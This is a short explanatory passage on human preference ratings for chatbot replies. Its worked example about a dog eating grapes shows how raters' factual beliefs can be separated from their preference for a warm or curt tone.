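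If someone tells the first four raters the truth about grapes, they may all switch to B. The vote would then be eight to two for B, although nobody's taste has changed. This is plausible because earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that people's judgements of a reply's correctness match their judgements of its overall quality almost perfectly. But that match might also arise because people more readily believe replies they like. The developer should therefore ask a vet whether the claim about grapes is true instead of relying on the raters.

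She can then test tone separately by writing reply C, which is as warm as A but gives the same advice as B. B and C differ only in tone, so we should expect the raters to prefer C to B by nine to one. A and C are equally warm, so anyone who prefers A to C probably has a false belief about grapes. A personalised chatbot could then give B to the one rater who prefers a curt reply and C to the other nine, while still telling all ten to call a vet.
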